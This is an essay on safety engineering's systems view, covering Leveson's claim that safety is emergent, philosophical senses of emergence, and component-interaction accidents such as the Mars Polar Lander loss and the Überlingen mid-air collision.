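# Safety as an Emergent Property of Systems

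## Basic terms and the origin of the systems view

Safety engineering is the work of keeping aircraft, chemical plants, power stations and other dangerous systems from harming people or destroying things of value. For much of the field's history, engineers have assumed that accidents happen when something breaks, so a system is safe if all its parts work correctly. Supporters of the systems view reject this assumption. The best known, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that safety depends on how machines, operators and organizations interact, and that checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

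The question of whether correct parts make a safe system now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Researchers can prove certain statements about some AI models. For example, they can prove that an image classifier will keep its answer as long as each pixel of a picture changes by less than some small amount. People then call the model "verified". But a hospital that installs the classifier uses it alongside scanners, record systems and hurried doctors, and the proof covers none of them. Even if the hospital obtained the same kind of assurance about all of these, it would know that the whole system was safe only if correct parts always make a safe system.

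### What the words mean

Much of the argument depends on a few words that engineers use more narrowly than other people do. A car can illustrate each of them.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, regard as unacceptable. A collision that injures someone is a loss, and so is one that only wrecks the car. The definition in NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes destroyed property, failed missions and environmental damage. *Safety*, in engineering, is freedom from losses. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its environment. A car that follows a lorry too closely to stop in time is in a hazardous state, although it will hit the lorry only if the lorry brakes.

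Engineers choose where to draw the *system boundary*, the line between the system and its environment. A brake designer may draw it around the car, which leaves a tired driver in the environment. A road authority has to draw it around cars, drivers, junctions and signs, so the tired driver is part of the problem it has to solve.

A *specification* states what a component must do and under what conditions, for example that the brakes must stop the car from 100 km/h within forty metres on a dry road. *Verification* means showing that the component meets its specification, by test, inspection or proof. A test driver can verify the brakes by measuring the stopping distance, but the test doesn't show whether forty metres is short enough. A *component failure* is a departure from specified behaviour, such as when a brake line leaks and the car takes sixty metres to stop. *Reliability* is the probability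 that a component meets its specification for a given time and under given conditions, such as the chance that the brakes still stop the car within forty metres throughout five years of ordinary driving.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked reliably, but avoiding the collision required more than they were designed to do. Similarly, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. A fail-safe device can break down every week without hurting anyone because it fails into a harmless state. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure inside may be higher and the damage worse.

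The example of a chemical plant that is reliable but leaks toxic material is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a specification that covers only output. If the specification also prohibited toxic releases, the leaking plant would be unreliable as well as unsafe. Someone would still have to know to add that requirement, though, and it would describe the plant as a whole and would not appear in the specification of any pump or valve.

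Computer scientists also use the word "safety", but in a different sense. In formal verification, a *safety property* states that a system never enters a given bad state, and its defining feature is that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The two roads at this junction never have green lights at the same moment" is a safety property. So is "this program never prints the letter q", even though printing a q is harmless. (A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, and no finite period of observation can refute it.) These definitions don't mention harm. A pacemaker that never sends a pulse satisfies the safety property "never sends a pulse at the wrong moment", but its wearer may die. A proof that an AI model satisfies a safety property therefore doesn't support any conclusion about losses until we know which property was proved.

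### Accidents as chains of failures

The older model treats an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson illustrates it with a pressurized tank. Moisture reaches the steel, the steel corrodes, the weakened wall bursts, and fragments injure people or damage equipment. Prevention means breaking the chain. Engineers can coat the metal or make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen to catch the fragments. This works well for a simple physical device, as Leveson grants, but it leaves out the manager who is short of money and keeps the pressure up in an old tank.

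The chain also has no natural beginning, and where investigators stop tracing it back can matter a great deal. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way and took the control cables with it. The pilot landed the plane because he had taught himself to fly it on the engines alone. Federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. Its floor also collapsed, and 346 people died.

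An event chain can include a link such as "badly designed door", so one could argue that the company was at fault here rather than the model. Leveson, however, criticizes the model for offering no rule for choosing the links. An investigator can stop at whichever event is familiar, easy to correct, or politically convenient, and call it the root cause.

Engineers built several standard methods on this picture. *Fault tree analysis* works backward from an undesired event, such as "the press closes on the operator's hand", to its possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all must occur together. Making the press run only while the operator holds down two separate buttons replaces a single cause with two joined by AND. If the causes are independent and their probabilities known, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so two safeguards that each fail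 once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million. If the causes are also rare, P(A or B) is close to P(A) + P(B).

That last figure is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and a shared power supply is enough to violate that assumption. Nuclear engineers could justify the assumption for a long time because their barriers worked on different physical principles. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, points out that this justification no longer holds once software replaces the physical devices.

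In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and works forward to the consequences. For example, a valve sticks shut, the flow stops, and a pump overheats. *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through the plant drawings section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities like flow and temperature, asking what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. Because HAZOP starts from deviations, it fits the label "chain of failures" less neatly than a fault tree does. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), still groups it with the failure-based tools, reasoning that the deviations matter to the analyst because they lead to component failures. She adds that most of these tools are fifty to seventy years old.

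Leveson's white paper explains why the failure-based approach, though old, has served commercial aviation well. Airliner designs change slowly, so what investigators learn from one crash still applies to the next aircraft. The approach works less well for systems that are new, rely heavily on software, or leave little time for testing.

### From missile silos to STAMP

The systems view of safety began in aviation. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people, and it blamed pilots for most of the accidents. Many flight engineers in industry disagreed and thought that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they did performance and structural strength. The term "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 paper by C. O. Miller, a pioneer of aviation safety.

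Explosions of intercontinental missiles could not be blamed on pilots, because the missiles had none. According to Leveson's history of the period, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. At one silo, the designers had planned the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface and firing it, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower the fuelled missile after an exercise. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, then the missile fell and exploded, turning the forty-foot-wide silo into a hole about a hundred feet across. Each designer on these projects had been responsible for the safety of his own component, and problems at the interfaces went unnoticed until too late. Other losses did come from component failures, as when a single failure in a hydraulic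 system let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people.

Fixing the Atlas would have cost so much that the military retired it and sped up work on its successor, Minuteman. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. A standard for the whole Defense Department, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. NASA built a similar programme after the Apollo fire of 1967 killed three astronauts. The missile engineers contributed mainly the practice of looking for hazards before the design was final, rather than waiting for the first accident, and of including the interfaces and the people in that search. They also developed the fault tree for Minuteman, a tool that today's systems thinkers criticize, though they claim the discipline that produced it as their ancestor.

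The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a pessimistic version of the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make accidents inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to stop it. A nuclear plant has both properties. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by Perrow, gives examples of systems with only one. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple and its failures are easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but somebody can always stand in for an absent teacher.

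Perrow defines a *system accident* as one in which two or more failures, possibly small, interact in a way nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and cascade. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow used the term sparingly, excluding Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He wanted society to abandon, scale back or completely redesign complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

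Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept most of Perrow's diagnosis but object to his fatalism. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or loosen the coupling. Perrow's own list of options includes redesign for looser coupling, so the two sides seem to differ mainly over how often such a redesign is achievable at an acceptable cost.

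Perrow's system accident requires failures, but the literature has confused it with accidents in which nothing failed. Suppose a car locks itself thirty seconds after its doors close, and a parent shuts the doors and goes to scrape the windscreen, leaving the key and the baby inside. The lock has worked as specified, and the parent has done something ordinary. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) used Perrow's term for accidents of this sort. In her later book, Leveson calls them *component interaction accidents*, which is clearer. Dulac and colleagues note that Perrow had concentrated on accidents that result from failures. Some of the confusion comes from the word "failure". Perrow counts a faulty design or procedure as a failure, whereas for Leveson a component that meets a bad specification has not failed, so he might well find a failure in the self-locking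 car and she would not.

While Perrow classified systems by their structure, Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, asked who controlled them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes safety as a control problem that runs from legislators through regulators and company managers down to the staff and the physical process. A different academic discipline studied each level, and Rasmussen had found that nobody could combine their models into a model of the whole system. He had also found that people often adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it.

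Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions at different times about the berth, the ship's transfer to that route, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to run things economically, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that such disasters come from an organization's gradual migration toward danger under competitive pressure, not from a coincidence of independent failures. If he is right, multiplying probabilities in a fault tree as though failures were independent is unsound even for systems without software, because the same pressure weakens all the safeguards at once.

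By her own account, Leveson had grown discouraged around 2000 because engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. Her 2004 paper drew on all of this earlier work and introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as inadequate control over a system's behaviour. Rasmussen had applied control ideas to the social and organizational levels but still described how an accident unfolds as a chain of events. Leveson also applied control ideas to the hardware and software, and to the design process. She called safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts. An engineer can state the reliability of a valve, but it is meaningless to talk about the valve's safety without considering the plant around it.

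The book (copyright 2011, usually cited as 2012) turned the model into working methods, chiefly STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for finding hazards in a design and CAST for investigating accidents. Leveson presents it as a return to the ideas of the 1950s, updated for present-day technology. She also reports that the new methods are more effective, cheaper and easier to use than the old ones, citing "our experience to date" in the preface.

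## What it means to call safety an emergent property

The systems view rests on Leveson's statement that safety is an emergent property, but people mean different things by "emergent". Some mean only that a machine's behaviour depends on how its parts are connected. Others mean that no study of the parts and their connections could explain the whole. The first claim is obviously true but the second is very doubtful, so it matters which one the argument about safety depends on.

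### What Leveson claims

Leveson takes the idea from systems theory, which developed in the 1930s and 1940s in response to a limit of ordinary scientific method. Scientists usually take a thing apart, study the pieces separately and combine the results. This works when each piece behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and when the pieces affect one another in simple ways. Structural engineers can analyse a bridge this way. A gas has too many molecules to study individually, but they move so randomly that physicists can work with averages. Software, living things and companies have too many interacting parts to analyse completely and too much structure for averages to mean much. Systems theorists call this *organized complexity*.

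Systems theorists describe complex systems as a hierarchy of levels, each more complex than the one below. Every level has emergent properties, which Leveson calls "meaningless in the language appropriate to" the levels beneath. Her example is the shape of an apple. Biologists may eventually explain it in terms of the apple's cells, she writes, but it has no meaning in a description of the cells.

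In this theory, emergent properties come from limits on what the parts may do. Leveson discusses a chemical reactor in which one valve admits a catalyst and another admits water. Each valve can be open or shut, but the safety constraint excludes certain combinations, so it applies to the reactor as a whole and not to either valve alone.

As with a valve in a plant, she writes, nobody can assess the safety of a software module or a single human action in isolation. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but in a crowded shopping mall it is just as reliable and no longer safe.

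People could take at least four separate claims from these passages:

- The *context claim*: safety is a relation between a system and its environment, so the same thing can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.
- The *interaction claim*: safety depends on how components interact, so a list of component properties that leaves out the interactions cannot settle whether the system is safe.
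- The *underivability claim*: nobody could derive a system's safety, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions.
- The *vocabulary claim*: we need concepts such as "collision" to state what safety requires, and these have no meaning for a brake or a steering unit.

### Surroundings and interactions

The gun example supports the claim about context. *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (Reich, 2016) calls properties of this kind *relational*, because they can't be defined without specifying what the system is dealing with. Security is its main example. Reich writes that cryptographers made enormous progress once they learned to define security against an adversary with stated abilities, such as a given amount of computing power and access to certain information.

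Safety does depend on context, but this separates it from reliability less sharply than the gun example suggests. Reliability depends on conditions too, and Leveson concedes in a footnote that excessive heat or magnetic interference can affect it. A specification fixes the conditions for reliability in advance, whereas safety depends on whatever conditions the system actually meets. Some hazards are also part of the component itself. A tank of chlorine contains poison wherever it is, even if it only hurts people who are nearby. Stoop (2016), in *Safety*, accepts that hazards may appear as emergent properties during operation, but wants designers to deal early with those that are intrinsic to the technology.

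A property can also depend on its surroundings without being emergent. A suitcase weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, yet weight is the textbook example of a property that doesn't emerge. For the gun's danger to count as emergent, we have to move the system boundary from the gun, which leaves the shoppers in the environment, to the mall. The gun and the shoppers are then both parts of the system, and the danger lies in how they interact. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, builds a general theory on this kind of shift. He argues that talk of levels has caused confusion "and at times mysticism", and that emergence depends on scope, meaning how much of the world a description covers.

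According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergence*, the English writer G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1875 to contrast emergent effects with *resultant* ones, which we can calculate by adding or subtracting the effects of separate causes. The weight of a loaded lorry is resultant because it is the lorry's weight plus the load's.

Reich gives a more general definition. Let α be some property, and let comp be an operation that joins parts S₁, …, Sₙ into a whole. The property is *compositional* if some function f satisfies

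α(comp(S₁, …, Sₙ)) = f(α(S₁), …, α(Sₙ)).

In words, if we know how much of the property each part has, we can work out how much the whole has. Mass passes this test, with f as addition. Reich calls every property that fails it emergent. One example is the resonance frequency of a circuit made from a resistor, a coil and a capacitor. None of the three has a resonance frequency, so there is nothing to put into f. But electrical engineers can easily calculate the frequency from *other* properties of the parts. In the simplest case it is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance.

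Safety fails the test too. Suppose two traffic lights at a crossing are each green for thirty seconds and then red for thirty seconds. If one turns green just as the other turns red, they keep the two streams of cars apart. If both turn green together, they send the streams into each other for half of every minute. Each light on its own is equally safe in both arrangements, and only their relative timing differs, so the safety of the crossing can't be calculated from the separate safety of the lights.

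An engineer who knows the timing of the lights can tell whether the crossing is safe. She can also write the timing into the component specifications, so that one light must turn green on the minute and the other on the half-minute. Together, the specifications guarantee that the lights are never green at the same time, provided their clocks agree. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of how engineers argue that systems are safe, generalizes this point by saying that once we have divided a system into components, we can restate its safety as a combination of component properties. The interaction claim therefore rules out only those lists of component properties that omit the interactions.

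This is the usual meaning of "emergent" in safety work. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, apply it to air traffic, where the interacting elements include controllers, pilots, machines and procedures. The certification company DNV uses the same meaning in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, which criticizes the habit of treating component reliability as a stand-in for safety. Properties easily qualify as emergent in this sense. The philosopher William Wimsatt, whose definition is close to Reich's, thinks very few properties in nature are independent of how the parts are organized. If he is right, nearly every other property that engineers care about is emergent too.

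### Could anyone derive safety from the parts?

Some of Leveson's wording could suggest the underivability claim, which is far stronger. She writes that the emergent properties of a level are "irreducible". In philosophy that word often means that even someone who knew everything about the lower level could not deduce the higher-level property.

Most philosophers who discuss emergence accept that the whole depends on its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as combining this dependence with some autonomy. Philosophers often express the dependence as *supervenience*, meaning that the whole cannot differ unless its parts or their arrangement differ. Two crossings that are alike in every lamp, wire, car and driver, and in how these are arranged, are therefore equally safe. Two very different crossings can also be equally safe.

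Philosophers disagree over how much autonomy the whole has. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if truths about it cannot be deduced from truths about the lower level even in principle. The usual candidate is consciousness. Some philosophers think that even a complete description of the brain would not entail what it is like to see blue. Philosophers also dispute whether strong emergence exists, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Brian McLaughlin's verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for any real case.

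*Weak emergence* is compatible with deduction. Some writers use the term for any behaviour of a whole that is surprising given the rules for its parts. In Mark Bedau's more exact version, we can derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts, but only by working through every interaction step by step, as a computer simulation does. The behaviour of the two traffic lights is not even weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because we can predict what will happen from a single number, the offset between their timers.

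There seems to be little reason to think that safety is strongly emergent. Whether a car hits a lorry follows from where the two vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what their drivers do. Human behaviour may be impossible to predict in practice, but that would not make safety strongly emergent. Leveson's own example of an apple also counts against the claim that emergent properties cannot be derived from the components, since she says that its shape can eventually be explained in terms of its cells. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, a philosophical essay on her work, likewise concludes that she uses "irreducible" in a weaker sense than philosophers do, to cover properties that the components lack but that depend on how the components interact.

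The vocabulary claim does not imply the stronger view. Facts about brakes can help settle whether there will be a collision, even if the word "collision" has no place in a description of brakes, because we can define a collision as a moment when the distance between two vehicles falls to zero. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, about 28 metres per second, toward a stationary lorry. If the brakes take hold one second after the lorry comes into view and then need another 40 metres to stop the car, the driver must see the lorry from more than 68 metres away to avoid hitting it. The brake specification includes the 40-metre figure without mentioning lorries, but that figure, together with the speed, the delay and the distance at which the lorry comes into view, determines whether the car will hit it.

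Physicists do something similar when they connect the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, although no molecule has a temperature. So a difference in vocabulary doesn't prevent a derivation, as long as somebody provides a definition that links the two vocabularies. For safety, that definition must also include a judgment about what people find unacceptable, because an outcome is a loss only if people find it unacceptable. For example, someone has to ask a town's residents whether they mind the noise that brakes make at night, because testing the brakes can't establish that.

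### Emergence as ignorance

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who works on formal verification, suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance". In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he argues that whether something counts as emergent depends on our theories. A traffic jam looks emergent because it seems to act on the cars inside it. But if our model of drivers includes the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake and has to brake, the jam follows from the behaviour of the cars. Better models also predict phantom jams, which travel along a road as waves. Similarly, philosophers in the early twentieth century took chemical bonding as a leading example of emergence until quantum mechanics explained it.

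He applies this to what he calls *emergent misbehaviour*, meaning system failures that nobody predicted from the components, their interactions or the design. He thinks these failures are probably "just unexpected" rather than emergent, and that they all result from ignorance. Engineers may not know everything they will want from the finished system, everything each component can do, or every way the components can affect one another. The system can still fail for these reasons even if its parts and intended interactions have all been verified.

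The Boeing 737 MAX fits this diagnosis. Ladkin (2022) offered it as an example in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, where he asked colleagues for cases to use in a guidance document. The aircraft's hazard analysis assumed that if a software fault pushed the trim too far, the pilots could cut the power and correct the trim by hand. Under strong aerodynamic forces, this was almost impossible. Ladkin adds that people knew about the problem in the 1960s, but that later designers and pilots seem to have overlooked it. If a property is emergent because the analysts did not foresee it, the trim problem was emergent for Boeing's analysts but would not have been for their predecessors.

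Philosophers made similar arguments long before Rushby. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that a phenomenon is emergent only relative to what people know at a given time, and Ernest Nagel agreed in 1960. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not apply to strong emergence, which concerns what anyone could deduce in principle. The objection is fair, because the history of chemistry shows that people have been wrong about underivability before but cannot show that they are always wrong. The main argument against underivable safety is that we can derive safety for simple systems like the crossing and the braking car, and nobody has given a reason why larger systems should differ in principle.

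Rushby's argument does not affect the interaction claim. The two badly timed lights will send cars into each other whether or not anyone understands why, and a capacitor alone has no resonance frequency, even though engineers can calculate the circuit's. Rushby would call the frequency resultant because we can explain it, whereas Reich calls it emergent because the parts don't have it, so they disagree here only about the word. The context claim is unaffected for the same reason. The vocabulary claim still stands as practical advice, because someone has to think of the right concept before anyone can check a design against it.

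Weak emergence is a harder case. Rushby says it merely reflects the weakness of our current theories. Bedau had already argued that some systems really have no shortcut, and that this is a fact about the systems and not about us. Rushby nearly concedes this when he says some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. Every analysis simplifies, so analysts of these systems will remain ignorant of some things however hard they work. Rushby thinks widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable", and recommends designing systems to cope with surprises as well as trying to foresee them. Despite his deflationary view of the metaphysics, he is almost as worried about the engineering as Leveson is.

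Her engineering argument needs only the defensible claims. The context and interaction claims are enough to show that we cannot establish that a system is safe by approving its components one at a time. The vocabulary claim explains why a hazard analysis should begin with losses such as collisions, rather than with a list of parts. The underivability claim would undermine her position, because her method, STPA, looks for hazards by examining the commands and feedback that pass between components. This would be pointless if knowledge of components and interactions could never tell us whether a system was safe.

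*System safety engineering* (2014), an essay about Leveson's book, quotes her as writing that safety "must be controlled at the system level, not the component level". This doesn't follow from safety being a system property. A circuit's resonance frequency is a system property too, and a radio engineer can change it by swapping a capacitor. She needs to consider the whole circuit to choose the right capacitor, but after that she can do all the work on one component. Whether safety engineers can do the same depends on how completely they can translate a goal for the system into goals for its parts.

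### Dividing a safety goal among components

In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman (2009) tried to make that translation precise and then tested it on a vehicle. They started from their own method, Indirect Control Path Analysis, in which an analyst takes a safety goal for the whole system, finds the components that can affect it directly or through other components, and writes a subgoal for each.

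They gave mathematical definitions of *composable* and *emergent* behaviour. In Rushby's summary of the idea, the analyst looks for component subgoals g₁, …, gₙ that together are equivalent to the system goal G. If the analyst succeeds, the goal is composable:

G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ.

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. If the goal is emergent, the subgoals are not enough, and the equivalence needs some unknown extra element X:

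G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ X.

The analyst then tries to make X as small as possible. Black and Koopman also identified special cases in which partially decomposing an emergent goal is possible and useful.

Suppose G is "the car never hits anything". The subgoals might be that the radar reports every object within eighty metres, that the computer orders braking in time, and that the brakes respond within a fifth of a second. The car can meet all three subgoals and still crash, perhaps because the road is icy or because another computer is commanding acceleration. Those conditions belong to X. If an analyst thinks of the acceleration problem, she can add a subgoal that forbids acceleration during emergency braking, which makes X smaller. X still contains whatever she has not thought of or cannot assign to a component.

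The formula also predicts that when X fails and every subgoal holds, the system violates its goal but no component monitor detects the violation. This is a *false negative*. Black and Koopman looked for such cases in a semi-autonomous car system. They derived safety goals for its key subsystems, then ran an implementation of the vehicle with monitors for both the system and subsystem goals.

The subsystem monitors detected some of the system-level violations and missed others. Black and Koopman took the misses as evidence that the subgoals did not fully add up to the original safety goal. They also found that monitoring both levels revealed some safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed. The result supports using component monitors as a partial safeguard, but not as a replacement for a monitor on the whole vehicle.

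The experiment is weaker evidence about emergence. The misses show that these subgoals were incomplete, but not that every possible set would be, since a better analyst might have found and included the missing condition. This fits Rushby's view that X measures what the analysts don't know. It also fits the interaction claim, because the missing condition may well concern how two subsystems behave together. The experiment doesn't help us choose between these views, which may be two ways to describe the same gap.

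Rushby's own complaint is that the scheme "seems based on an impoverished view" of how local goals compose when components interact. His slides do not elaborate, but his paper *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) describes a richer alternative. Engineers specify how a component will behave on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way, then check that the other components make the assumption true. For example, the brakes might be specified to stop the car within forty metres *if* nothing is driving the wheels forward. The conflict with the accelerator then appears as an unmet assumption that engineers can check before the car is built, instead of remaining unnoticed in X. But the brake designer still has to realize that the assumption is needed. In the same paper, Rushby agrees that most notions of safety "emerge from the interactions of many" components, and he treats the search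 for missing assumptions as closely related to hazard analysis.

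## Accidents in which no component failed

If safety depends on how parts interact, some losses should occur in systems whose parts all work as specified. Such accidents, called component interaction accidents, are Leveson's main evidence that better components alone will not make systems safe. Safety engineers usually describe them in a few sentences. The official investigations of three of the four accidents below were far more detailed, and their findings fit the category less neatly than the short versions do.

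### Reliable trains and safe trains

Leveson mentions an automated train whose doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. If the designers remember only the first rule, the doors could work for ten years without a fault and then trap passengers when a fire stops the train in a tunnel. The doors would be staying shut exactly as specified, so they would be reliable even though they were unsafe.

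Now suppose the designers include both rules but buy cheap sensors. Every few days a sensor reports that a closed door is open, and the train cannot leave the station. The train is unreliable and passengers miss their connections, but it is safe because nobody gets hurt.

An operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable by definition, but ignoring it sometimes prevents an accident. Leveson observes that such operators receive praise when things turn out well and punishment when they don't.

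Engineers usually treat component failures as random. They can estimate how often a sensor breaks, buy a better one or fit a spare. But without a rule for emergencies, the doors will trap passengers in every tunnel fire, and a second set of identical doors would stay shut too.

### The reactor with frozen controls

Leveson takes her standard example from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who collected accounts of industrial accidents. A computer at a chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. This seems sensible because operators can find a fault more easily if the plant isn't changing.

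One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze its controls. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Every component worked. The catalyst and water valves held their positions on the computer's command, the relief valve opened under pressure, and the computer followed its instructions. But the plant also needed a rule linking the two flows, such as "never leave catalyst in the reactor without enough cooling water", and nobody had given the computer that rule.

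Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem, because freezing the controls is harmless most of the time. If a batch takes eight hours and the dangerous period lasts one minute, an alarm at a random moment has a 1 in 480 chance of falling within that period.

Leveson writes that "there were no component failures involved in this accident". That is slightly too strong, because either the gearbox was short of oil or the sensor was wrong, and without that fault the reactor would not have overheated that day. But neither fault could have overheated a reactor by itself, and any other alarm in the same minute would have had the same effect. Better gearboxes would therefore have made such an accident less likely without removing its cause.

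### Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to find out why. The spacecraft could not send data during its descent, so the board worked from designs and tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists seven plausible causes, including a landing site too rough to survive, but expresses "little doubt" that the engines shut down too early.

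The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a landing.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor give a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did. After two positive readings, the software recorded a landing and kept that record.

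About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the software began to act on its records. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "landed" position. The jolt was over by then, so the sensors looked healthy. But the software still had the old record of a landing, so it shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen and hit the ground at more than 70 km/h. Engineers on the next Mars lander project fixed the problem by adding one line of code to clear the old record.

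Leveson concludes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, which is only partly true of the software. It met the specification that its programmers received, because it sampled the sensors at the right rate, rejected any that were stuck, and waited for two readings from a good one. But it violated a system requirement not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. Engineers had left this restriction out when they turned the system requirements into a specification for the software. JPL repeatedly calls the result a software error.

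Another requirement was that the software start reading the sensors well before landing, because sudden jumps in the computer's workload had caused trouble on other missions. If it had started at 40 metres, it would not have read the false signals.

Engineers missed several chances to catch the flaw. In June 1997, a test of the legs revealed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the landing code without the specialist responsible for the sensors, and nobody raised the issue. A year after that, a team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no usable signal. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check that the sensors now worked, but did not unfold the legs again. The bad wiring was an ordinary component failure that was fixed before launch,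 but it had hidden the design flaw.

Adding sensors did not help either. The designers let any one leg stop the engines so that a dead sensor on another leg could not keep them running. This also gave a false signal three chances to do harm. If each leg has an independent probability p of producing a long enough signal, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)³.

After Mars Polar Lander was lost, engineers twice unfolded the three legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures. In JPL's analysis, three of the six resulting signals would have stopped the engines. Six signals are too few for a good estimate, but if each leg independently had a one in two chance of producing such a signal, the lander had a 7 in 8 chance of shutting down its engines early.

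### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet toward the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Two safeguards should have kept them apart. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping at least seven nautical miles between them. Each plane also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects other aircraft and coordinates its advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

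*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out the command to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both planes descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

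Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the controller had given no instruction, the BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS and climbed. The planes collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

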